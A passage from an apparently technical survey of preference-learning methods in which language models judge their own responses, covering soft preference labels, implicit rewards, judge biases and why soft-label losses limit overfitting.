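With the same setting, 0.5 becomes 0.80 and 0.9 becomes 0.96. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 leaves the labels unchanged, and setting it to 1 makes every label hard.

The correction raises weak preferences the most, so it also makes the labels more alike. Raw strengths of 0.6 and 0.9 differ by 0.3 before the correction but by only 0.12 after it. Even a raw strength of 0.5, which means no preference, becomes a label of 0.80. PSO limits the harm by keeping only the pair with the strongest preference for each prompt, which leaves fewer near-ties.

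Two responses from the same model are often about equally good, and a strength near 0.5 is then correct, so low strengths don't necessarily mean the judge is too cautious. Position bias may also explain some of the low strengths, since PSO averages over both orders of the responses. Statisticians call a judge calibrated if its choices are right 80 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. PSO's formula doesn't guarantee calibration, because it doesn't take into account how often the judge is right.

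The correction nevertheless makes a large difference. PSO's length-controlled win rate was 43.7 percent with it and 35.7 percent without it. Ordinary DPO, which ignores preference strength, reached 41.7 percent with the same judge. Training on uncorrected strengths was therefore worse than ignoring strength, and most of PSO's advantage depends on a good choice of $\eta$.

Zhai and colleagues say only that $\eta$ can be from 0.5 to 1. They don't report which value they used or how they chose it. If they tried several values and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result, GPT-4's verdicts influenced the labels, so PSO had some external supervision. Tuning $\eta$ against human preferences would also bring in outside information. Fixing the value in advance would avoid this, but the model can't check on its own whether that value is right.

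The formula also departs from the theory behind OSP and PSO. In their derivation, the ideal strength for a pair is $\sigma(w_1 - w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two responses' average chances of beating a response from a comparison model. These averages lie between 0 and 1, so the ideal strength can't exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Computing the averages exactly is impractical, so the researchers instead use the judge's probability for the pair, which can go up to 1. If $\eta$ is above 0.73, every label exceeds the theoretical maximum. PSO may still work well, but the support for its corrected labels comes from experiments, not the derivation.

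### Yes or no

Another way to avoid position bias is to show the judge one response at a time. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ask whether a response is correct or helpful and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their method's full name is Implicit Preference Optimization, and it is unrelated to a loss function with the same initials. The score is

$$p'_{\text{yes}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

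In one example, the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. A correct program scores 0.67, while a version with an extra line that returns 2 instead of 1 for the second number scores 0.35.

Each score rates a single response, so it doesn't measure how strongly one response is preferred over another. One could calculate that preference by comparing the scores' odds. The correct program has odds of about 2 to 1 and the faulty one about 0.54 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the correct program should win 79 percent of the time. Garg and colleagues instead use the scores only to pair the best and worst of four responses, as in Self-Rewarding, and then train with ordinary DPO.

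The researchers compared three ways of using GPT-4o mini as a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The model identified the better response 54.4 percent of the time with point scores, 80.9 percent with a direct choice between the two, and 82.6 percent with yes-or-no probabilities. The direct choice did better in mathematics, at 73.4 percent to 59.5 percent, perhaps because seeing two solutions side by side makes it easier to find the step where they differ.

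Garg and colleagues present the method as one that even a base model, meaning a model without instruction tuning, can use. Base models can produce the probabilities, but their quality varies. The base version of Llama 3 8B correctly recognized a proper refusal of a dangerous request 25 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 91 percent of the time. The researchers write that instruction-tuned models were consistently better, but their detailed results for mathematics include exceptions, such as Llama 3 8B, whose base version scored 77.2 percent and tuned version 55.0 percent. The judges in the training experiments were a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B Instruct, so the evidence for untuned base models comes only from the benchmark.

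How accurately a model grades responses depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Garg and colleagues use different prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct a prompt from a randomly chosen category, its average accuracy fell from 77.7 to 58.4 percent. To find good prompts, they had a GPT model write candidates and tested them on 50 labelled RewardBench examples per category, so the method used labels to choose its prompts, though it needs none to grade responses.

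### Implicit rewards

A model trained with DPO can grade responses without a judging prompt, because its implicit rewards rank them. Chen and colleagues use these rewards in a method called DICE.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that two responses have these invented log-probabilities:

| Response | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −210 | −214 | 4 | 0.4 |
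| Second | −190 | −191 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first response wins, although the trained model is far more likely to write the second, because the preference depends on how much each response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The preference strength is $\sigma(0.4 - 0.1) \approx 0.57$. With $\beta = 1$ it would be $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$, and the same response would still win. The size of an implicit preference therefore depends on $\beta$, a setting unrelated to the responses, much as PSO's strengths depend on $\eta$.

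DICE avoids this problem by using only the ranking. For each prompt the model writes 16 responses, and those with the highest and lowest rewards become a pair with a hard label. But $\beta$ also affects DPO training, and Chen and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 based on AlpacaEval 2.0 results. This kind of outside signal may also have influenced PSO.

Implicit rewards tend to favour long responses. In DICE's first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length from the reward, and search for the penalty that makes winners and losers most similar in length. This reduced the average difference to 21 characters, and the search needs no preference labels. The resulting labels agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4 percent for a separate reward model trained on the same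 preference data.

In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) call the difference between two log-ratios the implicit reward margin, which is 3 in the example above. They use it to build pairs from the model's own responses and to filter an existing set of labelled pairs, keeping the 70 percent with the largest margins. The margin is negative when the model's implicit reward is higher for the response labelled as worse, so the filter removes many mislabelled pairs. SeRA outperformed the other methods on most benchmarks when the researchers reversed 20 or 40 percent of the labels. The filter can also discard correct labels that the model hasn't yet learned, which may be the most useful ones. To keep one round's biases from dominating, from the third round onward Ko and colleagues average the rewards from the latest round and the one before, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

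*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, first called Selfee, as reading preference labels from the model's logits. The method computes the same implicit reward as DICE from the logits of the response's own tokens, without asking the model to answer A or B. Kim and colleagues train a model on 2,000 labelled pairs, have it write two responses to each new prompt, and mark the one with the higher implicit reward as the winner.

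The researchers then make limited use of the strength of each preference, giving the 10 percent of pairs about which the model is least confident a target of 0.9 instead of 1. To find these pairs, they approximate a more strongly aligned model by exaggerating the difference between the current model and the reference model. If a token's logit is 2.0 in the current model and 1.4 in the reference model, adding half of the difference to the current logit gives 2.3.

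The choice of reference model affects the labels too. Kim and colleagues started from a model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.6 percent and trained it for one more round, changing only how they labelled the pairs. The rate rose to 15.1 percent when they measured rewards against the original fine-tuned model, 13.7 percent when they measured them against the previous round's model, and 12.8 percent when they ranked responses by the current model's probabilities alone. The original model probably works better as a reference because the difference from it still includes what the 2,000 labelled pairs taught, while the difference from the previous round's model reflects only labels that the model gave itself. DICE uses the previous round's model, but it also mixes some of the original preference data into each round.

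All these implicit rewards extend preferences that came from another source. DICE and Selfee both began with labels from UltraFeedback, which both papers treat as human preferences although GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Kim and colleagues also tried to do without such labels. They used Mistral 7B Instruct as the trained model and its base version as the reference, so the reward measured what instruction tuning had made more probable. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1 to 11.6 percent.

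## How accurate are a model's judgments of its own answers?

A preference label helps the policy only if the judge tends to pick the better response. Researchers usually test this by giving the judge pairs that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the same winner. A judge that guesses will agree with people half the time, and no judge can agree with them every time because people often disagree with one another.

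### Agreement with people

OSP's judge starts with accuracy close to chance and improves with training. The table shows how often TinyLlama agreed with people after Zhai and colleagues trained it on different shares of the human comparisons. It also gives results for a conventional reward model trained on the same data.

| Judge and task | No human data | 2% | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
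| TinyLlama, helpful dialogue | 45% | 57% | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| Reward model, helpful dialogue | 41% | 53% | 56% | 62% | 62% |
| TinyLlama, summaries | 52% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Reward model, summaries | 44% | 57% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

Training on the first 2 percent of the data, about 1,500 comparisons for dialogue and 1,850 for summaries, brings roughly half of TinyLlama's total improvement. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 67 percent on summaries without this training, and TinyLlama needed a tenth of the data to match it.

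A judge that is right only 57 percent of the time can still be useful. OSP's final policy scored 0.955 for helpfulness with 2 percent of the data and 0.958 with all of it. One likely explanation is that random errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel over thousands of pairs, while correct labels keep pushing it the same way. Errors with a common cause, such as a bias toward long answers, don't cancel, so the kind of mistakes a judge makes can matter more than how many it makes.

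The test pairs came from existing datasets, so TinyLlama wrote none of the responses. In training, it has to compare two of its own responses, which are often closer in quality and may contain the same mistakes.

For PSO, Zhai and colleagues checked whether a judge is more often right when its preference is stronger. They grouped pairs by preference strength and plotted the share of correct verdicts in each group. The share rose with strength for both Llama 3 8B and TinyLlama, and also when the strengths came from point scores or a reward model. This is the main evidence that preference strength indicates how likely a verdict is to be correct.

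However, only one of these plots uses human labels, which come from MT-Bench and rate answers by other chatbots. The remaining plots, including the one for Llama 3's own responses, count a verdict as correct when it matches a strong external reward model, although the paper's text describes this as agreement with human preferences. So none of the plots compares the model's judgments of its own answers with human judgments. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, they will sometimes agree because of that bias.

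Newer and larger models are much better judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, accuracy ranged from 64.5 percent for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench's human preferences, it ranged only from 79 to 85 percent. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

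$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge's verdicts match the human labels, and $p_e$ is how often they would match by chance. Kappa is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The highest kappa on MT-Bench was 0.51, from a judge that agreed with people 85 percent of the time. Chance cannot explain all of the difference between these two figures, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. If a third of verdicts matched by chance, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85 percent figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and these probably account for much of the remaining difference. Self-training is likely to produce many such pairs.

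### Order and length

Researchers measure position bias by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model used for PSO's main results, was inconsistent on 76.2 percent of pairs in a sample of 1,120. The figure was 44.4 percent for Qwen3 4B and 25.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

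Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that random noise alone cannot make a judge reverse its verdicts at very high rates when the order of the answers is swapped. If a judge with no position bias picks a given answer with probability $q$ in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than one half. Their panel of judges from four open model families reversed 55.4 percent of verdicts, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8 percent.

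Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's share of wins differed from 50 percent by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Simply repeating the test would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because it gave nearly the same verdicts each time. Order also tended to matter more on harder questions. The median judge changed its verdict on 9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 percent of the harder JudgeBench pairs, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

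OSP and PSO average the results from both answer orders, which prevents an answer from being preferred just because it comes first. But if Llama 3 is as inconsistent with PSO's prompt as it was in the 2025 test, most of its preference strengths are averages of two conflicting judgments.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Zhai and colleagues observed that OSP's judge tended to favour longer responses and that the trained models wrote longer ones, but they don't report the size of the bias. For PSO, they found that preferred and rejected responses differed less in length when the preference was stronger. For that judge, this counts against the worry that confidence is highest where length has the most influence.

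Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though the researchers caution that they used only one judging prompt. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges showed a length bias, and the fourth, Skywork, did not. A result for one judge and prompt is therefore weak evidence about another. A preference for longer answers is not always a mistake, because the longer answer may be more complete.

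### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Models often pick their own answers over those of other models, but a strong model may do so because its answers are better. A study that measures self-preference bias therefore has to separate it from answer quality, and the studies published in 2026 do this in different ways.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, so every vote for its own answer was a mistake. Earlier studies had counted such votes as bias. The researchers replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge picks the third model's answer just as often, the cause is poor judgment, not favouritism. In the table, the fourth column is the third minus the fifth.

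| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |

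Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference tended to be greater in larger models, but some of the biggest differences are based on few questions, such as 20 for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics and 58 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all the sets on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average rating. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

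Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much larger effects. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give answers from 20 models a score out of ten, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. They counted how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. The difference was significant for 17 of the 20 models, but 9 of those were biased against their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own by 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own by 23.

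The assumption that the answers are equal in quality is weak. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin within which answers counted as equal. The subtraction doesn't solve this, because it accounts for how a model scores other answers but not for how other judges score that model's answers. So if most judges score LongCat's answers highly, LongCat will seem to favour itself.

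Awuni and colleagues show that such a comparison can be misleading. When they compared each judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others, the result had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. They therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, testing, for example, whether Qwen's answers did better with a Qwen judge than with other judges. Every family's answers did better with a judge from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and using human verdicts to control for quality did not reduce the effect. But no judge graded its own answers, so the result concerns related models.

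The better-controlled studies suggest that self-preference bias is usually small, with some large exceptions, and much smaller than raw self-voting rates imply. In self-training, the policy usually writes both responses, so a fixed bonus for its own work would cancel out. Self-preference matters more when the responses come from different models, as in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the judge scores the current model's answers alongside the original model's.

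A preference for familiar text would not cancel out when a judge compares two of the policy's responses, because one is usually more typical of the policy than the other. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family, and that controlling for this reduced their preference for those answers by 61 percent. This is a correlation, so familiarity may not be the cause. Chae and colleagues note that familiarity should also have produced self-preference in their blind test, which found none. If familiarity does influence the judge, self-training will favour whatever the policy was already likely to write, even if the judge treats other models fairly.

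Telling a judge who wrote something has a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled sets of similar quality as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with the other label, while the true source made almost no difference. On research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1. PSO avoids this problem because its prompt doesn't name an author, but the problem might affect a method that asks a model to revise "your previous answer" and then grade the result.

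### Shared mistakes

Even different models make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten carry only as much information as

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. When one model both writes and judges, the same weights do both jobs, so the overlap is probably greater.

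*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. As a result, the judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or family.

An invented example shows why this is a particular problem for self-training. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of its own responses:

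- In 80 pairs, the worse response contains a slip, such as a dropped minus sign. The model picks the better response 95 percent of the time, which gives 76 correct labels.
- In the other 20, the worse response repeats something false that the model has learned. It picks the better response only 20 percent of the time, which gives 4 correct labels.

The model is right 80 percent of the time overall, but it is least reliable where the policy most needs correcting. It labels 16 of the last 20 pairs the wrong way round, so training on them would strengthen the policy's false beliefs. A judge with the same overall accuracy but independent errors would get about 16 of those 20 pairs right, and its labels would help the policy unlearn those beliefs. The two judges would still score the same on a benchmark.

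In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers, and had models mark solutions as correct or incorrect. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct minus the percentage of all solutions that are correct. If 60 percent of solutions are correct and a model accepts 90 percent of those but also 60 percent of the incorrect ones, the gain is 9 percentage points. If it accepts only 30 percent of the incorrect ones, the gain is 22 points.

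Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of unrelated models. Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or a related model than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share of those written by unrelated models.

Besides shared mistakes, another possible reason is that some newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found signs of this, such as "let me check", in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs but only 1 to 2 percent of Llama 3's. The wrong answers that remain have already passed one check, so a second is less likely to catch them.

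Some questions may also be too hard for the model to judge, whoever wrote the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model tended to accept its own wrong answers but readily rejected clearly wrong answers it had not written. The paper attributes this leniency to the difficulty of the evaluation, which fits Roytburg and colleagues' results. An unrelated judge of similar ability would help with shared mistakes, but not with questions too hard for both models.

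### When checking is easier than solving

One reply to this argument is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking for repeated numbers. A model that makes an error while solving a problem might therefore detect it afterwards. Lu and colleagues did find that judging helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. Factual questions are different because a model usually needs the same information to check an answer, such as the date of a treaty, as it needed to produce one.

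But models that judged themselves gained only a little on every kind of task, even when answers were easier to check. Errors also don't necessarily become easier to spot as models improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether seven models' explanations of their answers helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and further training produced more accurate answers, but the explanations were no more helpful and sometimes less helpful, particularly for wrong answers. Adding relevant outside information did help.

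Preference training requires less of a judge than these tests do, because the judge only has to pick the better of two responses and can compare them. If one response avoids a slip that the other makes, comparing them may reveal it. Comparison doesn't help when both responses repeat the same false claim, and it can lead the judge to pick the wrong response when only one makes the claim and the judge treats it as true. Self-judgment is therefore better suited to correcting slips and missed instructions than false claims that the model treats as true. Where checking is easiest, as with Sudoku, a short program can do it without sharing the model's mistakes.

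## Why does preference strength reduce overfitting?

A pair with a preference strength of 0.6 is much weaker evidence than one with 0.95, but DPO gives both the same hard label and keeps pushing each winner and loser apart for as long as training lasts. OSP and PSO use a different loss, which stops pushing them apart at a distance that depends on the preference strength.

### Where each loss stops

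To compare the losses, we can measure how far training has moved a pair:

$$\Delta = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

As before, $\rho(y)$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The gap $\Delta$ starts at 0 and is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of 1 nat means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 2.7 times what it was when training began, and each further nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 again. The policy's predicted preference for the winner is $\hat p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

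In this notation, the DPO gradient given earlier becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(\hat p - 1)\,v, \qquad v = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative weight widens the gap. DPO's weight is negative whenever $\hat p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is below 1, which is true for every finite gap, however large $\beta$ is. The weight moves toward zero as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero or turns positive.

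Overfitting arises because each pair has only one label. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 60 prefer the first. If the dataset contained all 100 labels, 60 would widen the gap between the responses with a weight of $1 - \hat p$ and 40 would narrow it with a weight of $\hat p$. These effects would balance at $\hat p = 0.6$, the share of people who prefer the first response, and DPO would stop there. But a self-training loop with hard labels records only the winner, so there are no opposing labels to keep DPO from widening the gap further.

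One remedy is to give every pair the same finite target. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as identity preference optimization (IPO), which is unrelated to Garg's judging method of the same initials. Its loss and gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = 2\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)\,v$$

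The gradient is zero when the gap is $1/(2\beta)$, and beyond that point it pushes the responses back together.

OSP and PSO instead use the preference strength $p$ to restore the missing votes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\big[\,p \log \hat p + (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \beta\,(\hat p - p)\,v$$

The first term is DPO's loss, weighted by $p$. The second is DPO's loss with the winner and loser swapped, weighted by $1-p$. The gradient is zero when the predicted preference equals the preference strength, which happens at

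$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

These formulas follow the PSO paper. The OSP paper prints the loss without its minus sign and omits $\beta$ from one term of the predicted preference.

The table gives the stopping points for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss and label | Gap at which it stops | Growth in the winner-to-loser ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label, 0.5 | 0 nats | None |
| Soft label, 0.6 | 4.1 nats | 58 times |
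| IPO, any pair | 5 nats | 148 times |
| Soft label, 0.8 | 13.9 nats | About 1 million times |
| Soft label, 0.95 | 29.4 nats | About 6 trillion times |
| DPO, any pair | Never | No limit |

Spread over two responses of 300 tokens each, even 29.4 nats changes each token's probability by only about 5 percent.

IPO's stopping point corresponds to a soft label of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ for any $\beta$. So if the losses share the same $\beta$, IPO trains on every pair as though its winner were only slightly better. This works well for pairs that are nearly tied, but it leaves clear preferences mostly unlearned.

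The soft-label loss also reduces the damage from doubtful labels before a pair reaches its stopping point. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO pushes hardest when the policy disagrees with the label, which is likely when the label is wrong. Suppose the judge picks the worse response with a strength of 0.55, but the policy gives it only a 30 percent chance of winning. DPO pushes toward the worse response with a weight of 0.70, and the soft-label loss does so with a weight of 0.25.

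These stopping points are simplified because they treat each pair separately. All pairs share the same parameters, so training on one changes the gaps for the others, and a real run settles where the updates from thousands of pairs roughly balance. A DPO run also ends after a fixed number of steps, long before any gap becomes infinite. The formulas describe what each loss pushes toward, and a short enough run can avoid overfitting with any of these losses.

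### The gap in OSP's derivation

Zhai and colleagues derive their loss from an objective like that of RLHF, not from the votes of 100 people. They replace the reward with the average chance that a response beats one from a comparison model. This derivation limits the ideal strength to 0.73, but OSP and PSO instead use the judge's probability, which can go up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the derivation gives a target gap of at most 10 nats, while the judge's probability can give one of any size.

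The substitution can make a large difference. Suppose the comparison model always writes the same response, which A beats 80 percent of the time and B beats 40 percent of the time. The derivation gives a target of $\sigma(0.8 - 0.4) \approx 0.60$ and a gap of 4 nats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should beat B at odds of 6 to 1, so an accurate judge would report 0.86, and training would push the policy toward a gap of about 18 nats, more than four times what the stated objective requires.

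The loss does have a sound derivation from a different starting point. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the aim is to maximize reward, as in ordinary RLHF, then the ideal predicted preference is exactly the share of people who prefer the winner. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) derive essentially the same loss this way in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*.

This route gives up an advantage that Zhai and colleagues claim for OSP, namely that it doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model and might capture cyclic preferences. The judge can report that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a strength of 0.7. But the policy can't reproduce this cycle, because its implicit rewards put all three responses on one scale, so the three gaps must add up to zero. Each label sets a target gap of 8.5 nats, but the loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero.

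The main argument about overfitting still holds, because any target below 1 gives a finite stopping point. The derivation doesn't show that these stopping points are the right ones, which depends on how well calibrated the judge's probabilities are.

### Does the difference show up in training?

In OSP's own test, the soft-label loss did best, followed by IPO, and DPO was ineffective. Zhai and colleagues trained TinyLlama with each of the three losses on pairs that it had written and judged. The results, like those of OSP's pairing experiment, are training curves for one small model on one task.

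Their evidence that DPO overfits human labels is weaker. After one pass through the helpful-dialogue data, DPO scored 0.896 on average, below the 0.919 of ordinary fine-tuning, and its responses were wordy and repetitive. But the standard deviation across DPO's four runs was 0.041, larger than the difference between the two methods. On summaries, DPO scored higher than fine-tuning, 2.24 to 1.93.

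For PSO, Zhai and colleagues trained a judge on helpful dialogue and then had the policy train itself on questions from a baking forum. They compared PSO with Self-Judge, another group's method, which also takes each verdict from a single token but trains with DPO. On the baking questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.848, Self-Judge 0.839 and PSO 0.925. The pattern was the same on questions about academic life, with Self-Judge again slightly below the fine-tuned model. Self-Judge's lower scores are consistent with overfitting, though the two methods may differ in more than their loss functions.

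Kim and colleagues give the clearest picture of overfitting as it happens. Their method, margin matching, calculates the preference strength from the difference in quality between two responses:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the responses' scores, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor that the researchers tuned on validation data. With the soft-label loss, training stops widening a pair's gap at $\gamma m/\beta$, so a four-point difference in scores allows a gap four times as wide as a one-point difference.

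The researchers trained Gemma 7B for three epochs, or passes through the data, using GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback. They tracked the difference in implicit reward on validation pairs, which the model hadn't trained on. The difference rose gradually for both DPO and margin matching during the first two epochs. In the third, it jumped for DPO, and the model's score on MT-Bench fell. With margin matching, the difference stayed moderate and the score rose. Margin matching had done worse in the first epoch, perhaps because it learns more slowly.

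The reported MT-Bench scores were 7.53 for margin matching and 7.40 for DPO, on a scale from 1 to 10. That difference is small, and another result from the same experiment suggests the scores are noisy. DPO's score fell by 0.47 when the researchers removed the 6 percent of pairs with tied scores from its data, and the loss of so few uninformative pairs can hardly explain a drop that large.

The benefit was larger in another experiment with noisier labels, where Kim and colleagues trained the model on Reddit answers and used votes to measure quality. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. In both experiments the preference strengths came from outside the model, so the results support the margin-matching loss but don't show that preference strengths estimated by the model itself are good enough.

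### A finite stopping point is not enough

DPO's infinite target is not its only problem, since a finite target does not always help. The simplest way to set a finite target is constant label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft label. When $\beta = 0.1$, a label of 0.9 stops each pair at 22 nats, and a label of 0.8 stops it at 14. Kim and colleagues subtracted 0.1 or 0.2 from every hard label, and both versions scored 7.12, below DPO's 7.40.

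IPO also gives every pair the same stopping point, and its results are mixed. It beat DPO in OSP's test, but in PSO's test it made responses shorter and worse. In Kim and colleagues' experiment it scored 6.50, lower than the model's score before preference training. Some of these failures may come from the choice of $\beta$, which affects IPO's target differently from DPO's.

So the stopping point probably needs to vary between pairs. There is also evidence against the loss that OSP and PSO use. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested this loss under the name conservative DPO, a name Kim and colleagues instead use for constant smoothing. The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with soft labels from a larger version that also judged the results. The soft-label loss did worse than DPO on a dataset of everyday plans, such as the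 steps for going to see a film, even though many labels indicated only moderate confidence, which should have suited soft labels. The model beat the larger PaLM 2's plans 76 percent of the time with the soft-label loss and 83 percent with DPO. Against GPT-4's plans, the figures were 36 and 66 percent.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good responses. On average, the soft-label loss gave the most accurate predictions of which response the judge would prefer. But in the experiments, each model wrote by always choosing its most likely next token, so the results depended on which response the model ranked highest.

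A model can predict preferences well and still favor the worse response. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the worse of two responses, and the better one has a preference strength of 0.6. The soft-label loss stops after raising the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's 58-fold, which still leaves the worse response 17 times as likely. DPO keeps raising the ratio and can eventually make the better response more likely, so in this case what looks like overfitting is useful.

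This may not be a flaw in the soft-label loss, because the penalty for leaving the reference model is meant to limit how far weak evidence can move the policy. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger move. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same pair would stop at 8.1 nats, enough to put the better response ahead. Comparisons between DPO and soft labels therefore depend on whether the researchers chose a suitable $\beta$ for each.

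### Weighting pairs instead of stopping them

Like other methods, soft labels reduce the influence of doubtful pairs from the first training step onward, but only soft labels set a finite stopping point.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) multiplies each pair's loss by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the preference strength. A strength of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, 0.6 gives 0.2 and 0.95 gives 0.9. In DPO, this reduces the influence of weak pairs, but the loss still drives their reward margin toward infinity.

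*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* uses the same factor inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(2p-1)\Delta\big)$$

This also reduces the influence of weak pairs, but it doesn't set a finite stopping point. If $p$ is exactly 0.5, the pair has no effect.

The table compares the losses for a pair with a strength of 0.6 and $\beta = 0.1$. Positive numbers mean the gap widens, and negative numbers mean it narrows.

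| Gap so far | DPO | Soft-label loss | Confidence weighting | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 nats | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 20 nats | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

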